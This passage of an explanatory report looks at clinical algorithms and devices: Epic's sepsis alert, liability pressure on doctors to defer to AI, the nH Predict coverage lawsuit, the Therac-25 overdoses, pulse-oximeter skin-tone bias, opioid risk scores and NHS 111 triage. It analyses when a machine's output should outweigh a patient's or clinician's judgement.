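
Both habits were reasonable on an ordinary day, because most dose warnings at UCSF were not worth acting on and most barcode confirmations were right. But the dose warning was the only automated check that could detect the absurd amount, and staff had stopped trusting it because it appeared too often. They still trusted the scanner, which could not detect the problem. The organisation also contributed to almost every step. It chose the unit on the screen, the 5% rule and the number of warnings, and it staffed the ward with a nurse who didn't know whom to ask.

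### How many alerts for one case of sepsis?

UCSF's order-entry software came from Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of hospital records software. Epic also sells the best-known sepsis alert. Its first version was a conventional statistical model that recalculated a score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published a large test of its accuracy.

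That test was *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021). It covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (6.6%). At the alert threshold the hospital had selected, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly raised no alert in 83% of the stays without it (its specificity).

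A nurse who receives an alert needs a different figure, the chance that this patient has or will develop sepsis. That is the positive predictive value, or PPV, and it depends on how common sepsis is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Out of 1,000 stays at Michigan, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 of the 934 stays without sepsis. The PPV was therefore 22 out of 181, or 12%, which is a little over eight flagged patients for each one who had sepsis. This counts each patient once, however many times the score crossed the threshold, so nurses could have faced more alerts. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean about 26 flagged patients for each one with sepsis.

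Many of the true alerts also concerned patients whom doctors were already treating. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one in every 38 patients flagged, so staff who must assess every alert would assess 38 patients to find one of them. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse who estimated that half of his hospital's alerts were false, objected that checking them took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

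In 2023 Lyons and colleagues tested the first version at nine hospitals in one network and found that its accuracy varied considerably between them. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, returned to Michigan's records and counted only scores from before doctors had begun treating the patient. On those scores, the model ranked patients about as well as chance. Much of its apparent accuracy seems to have come from data, such as orders for tests or antibiotics, that existed because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An alert that looks like an independent opinion can therefore partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion.

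Epic responded, according to Scientific American, that studies in clinical settings found that the model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better. In a randomised study that supports Epic, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed doctors and pharmacists the alerts for half of about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. A mediocre alert can evidently help when it brings in a pharmacist who can speed up the antibiotics. But the trial tested the alerts together with the staff's response, so it doesn't show that the score would be a safe basis for automatic orders.

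For the second version, Epic changed the definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore cannot be applied to this version. One hospital's results with it also cannot be applied to another hospital, which may have trained the model on different patients and set a different threshold.

### Agreeing with the machine for protection

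A clinician who thinks an alert is wrong may still follow it for fear of how overriding it would look in court. Two experiments that used members of the public as stand-ins for jurors suggest that this fear is reasonable.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI system recommended a treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, doctors got no comparable benefit from rejecting the advice and giving standard care. The second result is more worrying because standard care is normally a doctor's best legal defence, yet following the non-standard advice looked no riskier for the doctor.

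In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 72.9% when the AI had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed. When the story included no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result when the AI had also missed the bleed. Disagreeing with the AI therefore increased the radiologist's risk, but agreeing with it did not clearly reduce that risk. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the penalty for disagreeing, at least in the brain-bleed case.

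The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against negligence claims, has a foundation that funds research on conscious deference, in which a doctor knowingly follows an AI against their own judgment. For example, a doctor might think option A has an 80% chance of being right and option B 20%, but choose B because the AI recommends it and a bad outcome after rejecting its advice would be hard to defend. A panel of patients who read six imagined consultations for the project thought the clinician would be blamed for a bad outcome either way, but especially after rejecting the AI's suggestion. They also said a disagreement between the doctor and the AI would leave them unsure whom to trust, which gives the doctor another reason to avoid one.

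The brain-bleed percentages give a rough estimate of when following the AI would lower a doctor's legal risk. Suppose that a patient is harmed whenever the doctor picks the wrong option, that every harmed patient sues, and that the doctor loses 73% of cases after overruling the AI and 50% after following it. In the 80/20 example, overruling the AI by choosing A leads to a lost case about 15% of the time (0.20 × 0.73), and following it by choosing B does so 40% of the time (0.80 × 0.50). Even a doctor who cared only about lawsuits should therefore overrule the AI. Following it is legally safer only when the doctor's confidence in A falls below about 59%.

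The inputs are crude because they come from laypeople reading about one missed scan, but they suggest that the pressure mainly affects close decisions. That fits the Society's version of the problem, in which doctors defer to the AI when its suggestion looks second-best and reject it when it looks plainly wrong. Deference in close decisions is also hard to detect, because each decision is defensible on its own. Doctors who overestimate their legal risk would defer more often than their actual risk justifies.

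### A forecast with a payment attached

An insurer's prediction can lead to a decision about payment through a similar chain of steps. nH Predict is a program that forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, a company that reviews stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities for health insurers. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the program compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs call it AI and the company calls it a care support tool, but neither label establishes what kind of model it is.

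UnitedHealth Group gives its account of nH Predict in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The program estimates how long a patient will stay, how much function they are likely to recover, their risk of returning to hospital and the help they will need at home, so that staff can arrange home care or equipment in time. About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow the patients. They may approve further coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay still qualifies, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, decides by applying Medicare's criteria to that patient. The company says the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict.

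The company says that coordinators use the forecast to help set the date of the next review, although they still decide the schedule themselves. The forecast therefore has some influence even if the company's account is entirely true. Medicare pays for a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide, and coverage can end at each review. A patient with a forecast of 17 days may have a review a week earlier than one with a forecast of 24.

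Journalists at the health news site STAT described a much tighter link. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of their series, says that naviHealth pressed employees, under threat of dismissal, to keep patients' stays almost exactly to the forecast, with an overall target of within 1% of the projected days. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, dates the target to 2023 and traces it to internal company documents in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. An overall target leaves room for exceptions, but a coordinator who lets one patient stay an extra week has to make up the days elsewhere. Under such a target the forecast works as a directive, even if every screen labels it a guide and coordinators think it is wrong.

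In one case, a physician also cited the forecast. The STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth. Two days before the insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director used the program's estimate of 16.6 days in arguing that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that medical directors ignore the forecast, but it is only one case, from another insurer's plan, and a doctor can cite a number without relying on it.

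### What the Lokken families allege

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth Group in Minnesota (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Both men had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. According to Payerchin's summary of the complaint, an orthopaedic doctor ordered intensive physical therapy in June, but around 20 July the insurer ended his coverage, saying he could safely leave the nursing facility. The family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

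Dale Tetzloff, aged 74, had a stroke in October 2022, and the complaint says his doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 20 days. His wife appealed and won, but the insurer stopped again after 40 days. Tetzloff's estate is no longer a named plaintiff, though others have joined.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was in hospital with the fractures, that he had physical therapy in early July, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover his later care. It denies the central allegation, that nH Predict made the decision in place of a physician.

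A physician's involvement in a denial would not show how much independent judgement went into it. According to Potter, a separate suit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors rejected claims in batches, at about one a second. Nobody has shown that naviHealth's medical directors worked this way, and the company says physicians with eight to twelve weeks of training review cases individually.

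Some evidence comes from a Senate investigation rather than from either side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites the investigation's finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the insurer introduced the reviewing company and its software together, the increase could reflect the forecasts, naviHealth's staff and policies, or both. The company also says that naviHealth does not use the program for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals.

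### Why "90% wrong" is the wrong reading

The most widely repeated number in the case is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that patients won, and also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures apply to the same set of denials, then out of every 10,000 denials, patients appealed 20, won 18 and lost 2. The other 9,980 were never appealed, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

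The 20 are also unlikely to be typical. Families probably appeal more often when their case is strong or when somebody has the time and knowledge to fight. Some patients with equally strong cases will be too ill to try. An appeal can also succeed because the family sends in records that the first reviewer never had. Individual cases show how loosely the two rates are connected. Lokken's family lost its appeals, which don't count toward the 90%, while Tetzloff's wife won one and then faced a second denial.

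The same caution applies to industry-wide figures. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. Appeals therefore overturned roughly one denial in ten. That is a serious failure rate, and a minimum, but the 80% figure applies only to the denials that patients appealed.

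Reversals also concern coverage decisions, whereas nH Predict forecasts a number of days. To measure the program's error, one would compare its forecasts with the time patients actually needed. The recorded length of stay is not a reliable measure of that need if staff were aiming for the forecast. If the program predicts 17 days, the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the family cannot afford day 18, the record will show a perfect prediction even if the patient needed more care. If a company required its staff to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, the program would look accurate however much care patients needed.

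### Where the case stands

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two that survived, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes the company's response that the suit rests on "unfounded allegations" and that medical directors make the decisions.

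The March 2026 court order left the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage for later in the case. It requires the company to hand over documents on the program's goals, on any savings it expected on post-hospital care from buying naviHealth, and on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about such care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the data. To prove that the forecast functioned as an order, the plaintiffs will probably have to rely on personnel files and training materials.

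In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other policyholders, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed. At a hearing on 1 September, the court postponed the plaintiffs' expert disclosures to October and asked both sides to propose further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026), and a case tracker at Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September. The court also used the 1 September hearing to let the company add a defence based on the federal filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect alter prices filed with a federal regulator (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026). As of September 2026,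 the court had not certified a class or found whether the program or a physician ended Gene Lokken's coverage.

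## What happens when a device's reading contradicts what the patient feels?

A patient can have evidence that nobody else in the room has, such as burning pain or difficulty breathing. Staff have still believed a device over the patient. The cases described here involved a radiation machine running software begun in the 1970s, a light sensor on a fingertip, and a risk score based largely on prescription records, none of which relied on advanced AI.

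### Six overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made it, and eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

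The first patient was a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, who was having radiation after breast cancer surgery. She felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was not possible. Her skin was warm but unmarked. When it later reddened, her oncologist at first blamed her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back for more treatment. About two weeks after the accident, the hospital's physicist noticed a matching red patch on her back, as though a burn had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical treatment dose of about 200. She lost her breast and the use of her arm.

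| Accident | What the patient felt or showed | What the console showed | Early explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | Red-hot sensation | No printout kept | Disease or normal reaction |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Tingling shock, then burning | "No dose" | Faulty switch |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Striped red skin | Unknown | "Cause unknown" |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Shock, heat, a thump | 6 units of 202 | Electric shock |
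| Tyler, April 1986 | "Fire" on the face, a frying sound | "Malfunction 54" | Overdose |
| Yakima, January 1987 | Burning in the chest | 7 rads, from two test exposures | Beam on with parts out of position |

In the first Tyler accident, the display misled the operator. She had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on its side explained only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The dose monitor showed 6 units delivered out of 202, and the machine had only paused, so she pressed "P" to proceed.

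Her patient was alone in a shielded room with a broken intercom and an unplugged video display. When the first beam hit him, he felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. This was his ninth treatment, so he knew something was wrong. He was getting up to get help when a second beam hit him, and he pounded on the door until she opened it. A doctor saw intense redness but suspected only an electric shock, and the centre went on treating patients with the machine that day. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. He died five months after the treatment.

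The software had mishandled the operator's correction. X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because the equipment in the beam's path absorbs so much of it. If an operator changed the mode during the roughly eight seconds the machine took to set its magnets, only part of the program registered the change. The equipment moved into position for electrons while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The dose was too large for the machine's detectors to measure, which probably explains why the console displayed such a small one.

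### Why staff thought a burn was impossible

The Tyler operator had good reason to treat the message as routine. She testified that the machine often stopped for minor faults. She also testified that her instructors had told her it had "so many safety mechanisms", and that she understood from this that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Until then, the faults at Tyler had caused only inconvenience.

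Hospital staff who suspected the machine asked its manufacturer, AECL, whether it could be at fault. The physicist in Marietta asked whether the beam could come on without the magnets that spread it out, and three days later AECL's engineers told him it could not. Yakima's staff wrote to AECL in January 1986, and AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why neither a malfunction nor an operator could have caused the injury. The staff also X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her hip, and they did not.

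AECL's confidence rested on weak evidence. Its 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a switch, modified the part and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000-fold. Yet it had never reproduced the fault, and it told the FDA it could not be sure of the cause. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement was why staff had not believed their patient could have been overdosed.

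AECL also told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The Tyler physicist said AECL staff told him much the same in March 1986. The company already knew about the Hamilton case by then. Each hospital was therefore weighing what looked like a single strange complaint against the machine's seemingly clean record.

No one recognised the problem until after the second Tyler accident. The physicist there, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and had the operator repeat exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner describe how Hager and the operator found that the fault appeared only when she edited the prescription fast, as an experienced typist would. Hager first measured a dose of 804 rads, then realised his detector had reached its limit. After adjusting it, he found the dose was over 4,000 rads.

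That was ten months after the woman in Marietta said she had been burned. Staff at Yakima took about fourteen months to connect their first patient's injury with the machine, and did so only after a second patient there received an overdose because of a different programming error. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped a check on the position of the equipment when the counter was zero. The second patient died that April of complications related to the overdose.

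### How an oximeter can read too high

A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has oxygen attached. It shines red and infrared light through a finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Arterial blood surges with each heartbeat, so the device compares the part of each signal that pulses with the part that stays steady:

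R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

It then converts R to a saturation using a curve that the manufacturer made by comparing R with blood samples from volunteers. A common textbook approximation is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.8 means a saturation of 90%.

Dividing by the steady signal does not completely cancel out the effect of skin pigment, although in theory it should because pigment does not pulse. Melanin absorbs more red light than infrared, which can weaken the red signal and change the mix of wavelengths reaching the sensor. A curve based mostly on light-skinned volunteers may also fit other people badly. Researchers have not settled how much each of these contributes to the error. If R should be 0.8 but the device measures 0.72, it will display a reassuring 92% instead of 90%.

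The danger is hidden hypoxaemia, in which a blood test shows low oxygen although the oximeter reading looks acceptable. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which Henry and colleagues found hidden hypoxaemia in 3.6% of White patients, 6.2% of Black patients and 6.6% of Asian and American Indian patients.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a small error in a patient's oxygen reading could delay more than one treatment. *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen to guide medical treatment*, a letter to a medical journal, pointed out that guidelines recommended steroids for patients receiving extra oxygen. A patient whose reading was too high might therefore get both the oxygen and the steroids late. According to the letter, the steroids cut deaths by 18%.

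In a 2022 study of 1,216 patients with COVID-19, Fawzy and colleagues found that oximeters overestimated oxygen in Asian, Black and Hispanic patients compared with White patients. They used a statistical model to estimate how long this delayed doctors in recognising who qualified for treatment. Their follow-up, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, found actual delays in treatment and more readmissions among patients whose oximeters had read too high. After accounting for the delays due to oximeter error, the researchers found no significant racial or ethnic difference in time to treatment. They could study only patients whose blood tests had revealed severe illness, so the results exclude patients whose low oxygen nobody detected.

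These studies compare oximeters with blood tests and do not establish what the patients felt. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* examined one hospital's records of 748 adults with COVID-19 as they moved to intensive care. Their oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but median oxygen saturation in arterial blood was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. Staff could have noticed another difference without an oximeter, by counting breaths. White patients averaged 26 a minute, Black and mixed-ethnicity patients 31, and Indian and Pakistani patients 30.

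Researchers first reported the skin-tone problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. The FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but compliance was voluntary. The agency publishes a summary when it clears a pulse oximeter for sale, and Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters for Skin Tone Bias* reports that only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

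The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes stronger testing and labelling for medical oximeters. In April 2026 it was still a draft marked "Not for implementation", and its recommendations are not binding. The FDA expects some existing models already meet the proposed standard. If their makers submit the data and change only the label, the agency generally intends to review the change within 30 days.

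### A risk score and a report of pain

The Therac-25, which burned patients, was designed to measure the radiation dose it delivered, and an oximeter is designed to measure a patient's blood oxygen. An opioid risk score estimates how likely a patient is to misuse opioids, the class of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone, but it doesn't measure pain. A patient can be at high risk of misuse and in severe pain.

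The best-known US product is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss). It works with state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions and displays scores from 000 to 999. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, describes it as a machine-learning system and cites Oliva for its inputs, which include how far the patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy, how many prescribers they have, how they pay, and any criminal record or history of sexual abuse. The company does not publish the algorithm or its data sources, so outsiders can't test the score properly or confirm how much each factor counts.

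Several of these facts have innocent explanations. Someone in a rural area may have to drive a long way to a pharmacy, and someone with a complicated illness may need several specialists. If such a patient asks for stronger pain relief, a doctor who has just seen a high score may take the request as a sign of addiction and the patient's explanation as an excuse. The doctor then finds the patient less believable because of a score that doesn't measure pain.

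Bamboo Health replies that its scores are "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making", and that nobody should use them as the "sole justification" for providing or refusing a drug. Pozzi answers that doctors are expected to consult the system and take its output into account. A doctor could also follow the company's warning and still let a score decide a close case.

### Whose knowledge counts

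The anthropologist Brigitte Jordan, who compared childbirth in several countries, used the term "authoritative knowledge" for the knowledge people accept as grounds for a decision. *Birthing outside the system*, an Australian study of women who chose births outside mainstream care, stresses that such knowledge has power because people accept it, whether or not it is right. In one American hospital birth that Jordan analysed, a woman felt an overwhelming urge to push, but staff told her to hold back until a doctor had examined her and declared her ready.

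Clinicians can also contradict what a patient feels without using a device. In *Women's descriptions of childbirth trauma relating to care provider actions and interactions*, a woman recalls telling a midwife that she was going into premature labour. The midwife felt her abdomen and said that she was having no contractions. By the woman's account, staff ignored her and she then gave birth. Because the study collected accounts of traumatic births, it can't show how often women's own judgements were correct, but it does show that a clinician's physical examination can carry the same authority as a device's reading.

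The philosopher Miranda Fricker's narrower idea of testimonial injustice applies when a listener gives someone's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice about their social identity, such as race or gender. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi applies the idea to opioid scores and argues that doctors treat them as "markers of trustworthiness". BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve* (2023) sets out Pozzi's reasons: automation bias can lead doctors to believe a score over a patient without good grounds, misleading correlations can misclassify people (especially those from disadvantaged groups), and one system can spread the same error very widely.

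Jordan's concept fits the Therac-25 better than Fricker's. Nothing in the record suggests that staff disbelieved those patients because of who they were, and a man in Tyler fared no better than a woman in Marietta. Opioid scores are closer to what Fricker had in mind. But if a score depends on facts that correlate with poverty, even an unprejudiced doctor may discount a patient's word, and the prejudice, if that is the right word, is in the choice of inputs.

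Doctors can accept Pozzi's argument and still consider outside evidence, because opioid misuse kills people and some patients who misuse opioids have a strong motive to hide it. In a reply to Pozzi, Burns describes a prescriber who has to balance a high score against a patient's denial. How much weight the score deserves depends on its accuracy, and the published evidence on that is limited. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports discouraging results from the first external evaluation of a different score, made by Epic. Those results don't establish how well NarxCare performs, but they are a reason to ask for an external evaluation of it too.

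### Patients who felt well

COVID-19 also produced the opposite conflict. Early in the pandemic, doctors saw patients with oxygen saturations below 90% who were talking comfortably and sometimes using their phones. They called this silent or "happy" hypoxaemia. Breathlessness depends heavily on carbon dioxide levels and the effort of breathing. Some patients' lungs still stretched easily and cleared carbon dioxide but didn't take up enough oxygen, so these patients had little sense of danger.

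For these patients, it would have been bad advice to trust how they felt over the oximeter's reading. NHS England lent oximeters to people at higher risk to use at home, and told them to seek emergency care if a reading was 92% or below, even if they felt well. The same device could warn a patient who noticed nothing wrong, but could also falsely reassure a nurse whose patient was struggling to breathe.

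### Deciding between the report and the reading

A reading is good evidence against a patient's report only if the device would have shown something different had the patient been right. The Therac-25's low dose figure did not meet this condition, because an overdose could push the detectors past their limit and produce a low number. An oximeter reading of 94% is similarly weak evidence against breathlessness in a patient with dark skin, because oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen levels in dark skin. A reading of 82% in a patient who feels well is much harder to dismiss. However, Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues draft guidance on ensuring pulse oximeter accuracy across skin tones* notes that nail polish and poor circulation can also distort readings. Staff should therefore repeat the measurement on a warm, bare finger or test arterial blood.

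A second check is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's weakness. After the March accident at Tyler, engineers ran the machine for a day and the physicist confirmed its calibration, but nobody repeated the fast typing that caused the fault. The Therac-20, an older model, contained the same programming error. Leveson and Turner report that students at a Chicago centre kept triggering it, but this only blew fuses because separate circuits prevented the beam from turning on. A consultant recommended an independent sensor for the Therac-25's moving equipment in September 1985. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after four more overdoses.

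As with fluids for suspected sepsis, how sure anyone needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a severe radiation burn is 1,000 times as bad as a postponed session (an invented figure), a one-in-a-thousand chance that the patient is right is enough to justify stopping. The Tyler operator needed a working intercom and a rule against pressing "P" after an unexplained dose error, whether or not she believed that the machine had burned anyone. In November 1985, Canada's regulator had asked AECL to make such errors end the treatment, but the company only reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

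Opioid prescribing has no such cheap, safe option. Refusing a truthful patient leaves them in pain and may push them towards illegal drugs, while prescribing to someone who is misusing opioids may contribute to a fatal overdose. The doctor can at least look at the prescriptions behind the score, call the earlier prescribers and ask the patient why they drove so far. If the patient says the nearest pharmacy closed last year, the doctor can quickly check. No instrument can verify the pain, so the doctor still has to assess it by examining the patient and listening to them.

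## What happens when a triage script outweighs a parent's worry?

An adviser who answers England's 111 line, the National Health Service (NHS) number for urgent medical problems, cannot examine the patient and usually has no medical qualification. The adviser works from a script in software called NHS Pathways, which presents a series of questions and ends with a disposition, an instruction on what kind of help the patient needs and how soon, such as "see a doctor within six hours". NHS England (2026) counted about 53,000 calls a day in its provisional figures for July 2026. Of the triaged calls, 11.5% ended with a referral to the ambulance service and 15.5% with advice to go to an emergency treatment centre.

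### From answers to a disposition

NHS Pathways dates from 2005 and consists of branching questions written by nurses, paramedics and doctors. According to NHS Digital (2022), which ran it at the time, the questions follow a strict order. The first ones cover immediate threats to life, such as unconsciousness, and a worrying answer triggers an ambulance. Otherwise, the adviser picks the caller's main symptom and follows its pathway, which rules out serious possibilities before considering milder ones. The software does not diagnose, so it has pathways for vomiting and for rashes but none for sepsis or meningitis.

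The system is directive, but advisers still have some freedom. In a letter to a coroner, NHS England (2026) explained that advisers should ask follow-up questions when an answer is unclear, and should bring in a clinician when they reach the limits of their understanding or the caller gives three "not sure" answers. Every service that uses the software must have a clinician available around the clock. But NHS Digital considered it unsafe for non-clinical staff to use their own discretion on matters such as how much weight to give a caller's earlier visit to a doctor. Advisers therefore influence the outcome mainly by choosing the symptom, interpreting answers and deciding whether to ask for help.

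### Fourteen minutes on a Saturday

At about 4pm on 13 December 2014, Melissa Mead rang 111 from Cornwall about her son William, who had turned one just over two weeks earlier. He was vomiting more than before and seemed unusually tired. The adviser chose the pathway for vomiting, and the call lasted 14 minutes. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) goes through the recording question by question.

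| Topic of the question | His mother's answer | What the adviser did |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for every breath | No, but breathing slightly laboured | Asked too little about it |
| Limp or floppy | Not floppy, but limp: a lifted arm flopped down | Asked nothing further |
| Crying for over an hour | 45 minutes, now calmer, "just staring into space" | Selected "no" |
| Pain in the abdomen | No clear yes | Selected "no" |

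The triage advice was to consult a health professional within six hours. The investigators accepted "no" as an appropriate choice for both crying and pain. But the most useful information came after the "no", and it could affect the outcome only if the adviser asked more questions or called a clinician. The investigators thought the adviser should have recognised that the call was complex and done one or the other.

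Early in the call, the adviser noted that William was in "severe pain", although his mother never said so. The adviser later selected "no" for abdominal pain. Reading that answer as a "yes" would have shortened the deadline from six hours to two.

The script did not account for other signs. William's temperature had dropped after a day and a half of fever, which can be a warning of sepsis, but the software could not record a drop. He was also crying in the background throughout the call. A clinician might have recognised the cry of a child in distress, but the adviser had no clinical training and the script did not cover crying. The panel concluded that NHS Pathways had "limited sensitivity to red flags relating to sepsis".

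An out-of-hours doctor rang back at 6.52pm, within six hours but too late for a two-hour deadline. By then William was in bed and seemed peaceful. The doctor asked whether his mother would like to bring him to a clinic. She asked for his opinion, and he advised leaving William to sleep. At about 8.30 the next morning she found that William was not breathing. The panel believed that a doctor who had rung within two hours would have heard the crying and probably realised that William needed urgent care.

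Families also learn from a triage disposition how worried to be. Melissa Mead later told BBC Radio 4 that "we were told William's condition was non-urgent", The Independent reported.

### What the doctors missed

Doctors had missed William's illness before his mother rang 111. He had been coughing since September, and by November the cough was making him vomit. The panel found that his general practitioners (GPs) should have done more at three visits in October and November, such as considering antibiotics, a chest X-ray or a referral to a paediatrician. One GP prescribed an inhaler, but nobody checked whether it worked.

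The day before the 111 call, William's father took him to the practice with a fever. The father and the GP both remembered a temperature of 40°C, but the GP did not record it or measure William's heart rate. The panel concluded that the GP should have sent William to hospital. The out-of-hours doctor could not see these records, and the panel thought many GPs would also have missed the significance of the falling temperature. An expert told the inquest that there was "a very good chance" William would have survived if anyone had referred him urgently on either day.

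The panel also considered whether the GPs were "not necessarily listening to the parents". The GPs had no script and could weigh a mother's worry however they liked, so a freer conversation would not have guaranteed that her worry counted.

NHS England (2016) responded by delaying a new release of the software to add questions for young children. Under one change, a baby under one who felt cold or clammy, with no other symptoms, would get a recommendation at least as urgent as going to an emergency department within an hour, but William was about two weeks too old for this to apply. Another change might have helped him, because it expanded the guidance on confusion in children aged one to five and set a two-hour limit if the answer was yes. NHS England also said that advisers should check that callers felt understood and accepted the recommended care as reasonable.

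### How much should worry count?

The question arose again in 2022 at the inquest into the death of a child, Esma Guzel, in May 2019. The coroner, Dominic Bell, acknowledged that the script had changed since then, but objected that it still contained "no detailed assessment of the degree of parental concern". He also objected that it did not take into account whether a GP had already seen the child or what time the parent rang.

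NHS Digital replied that worry did count. In many pathways, the adviser asks whether the patient is too ill for normal activities. The notes on the adviser's screen mention that a carer "may feel that something is seriously wrong", and the adviser can treat that feeling as a yes. But because that line is in the adviser's notes, a parent who doesn't mention the feeling may never be asked about it.

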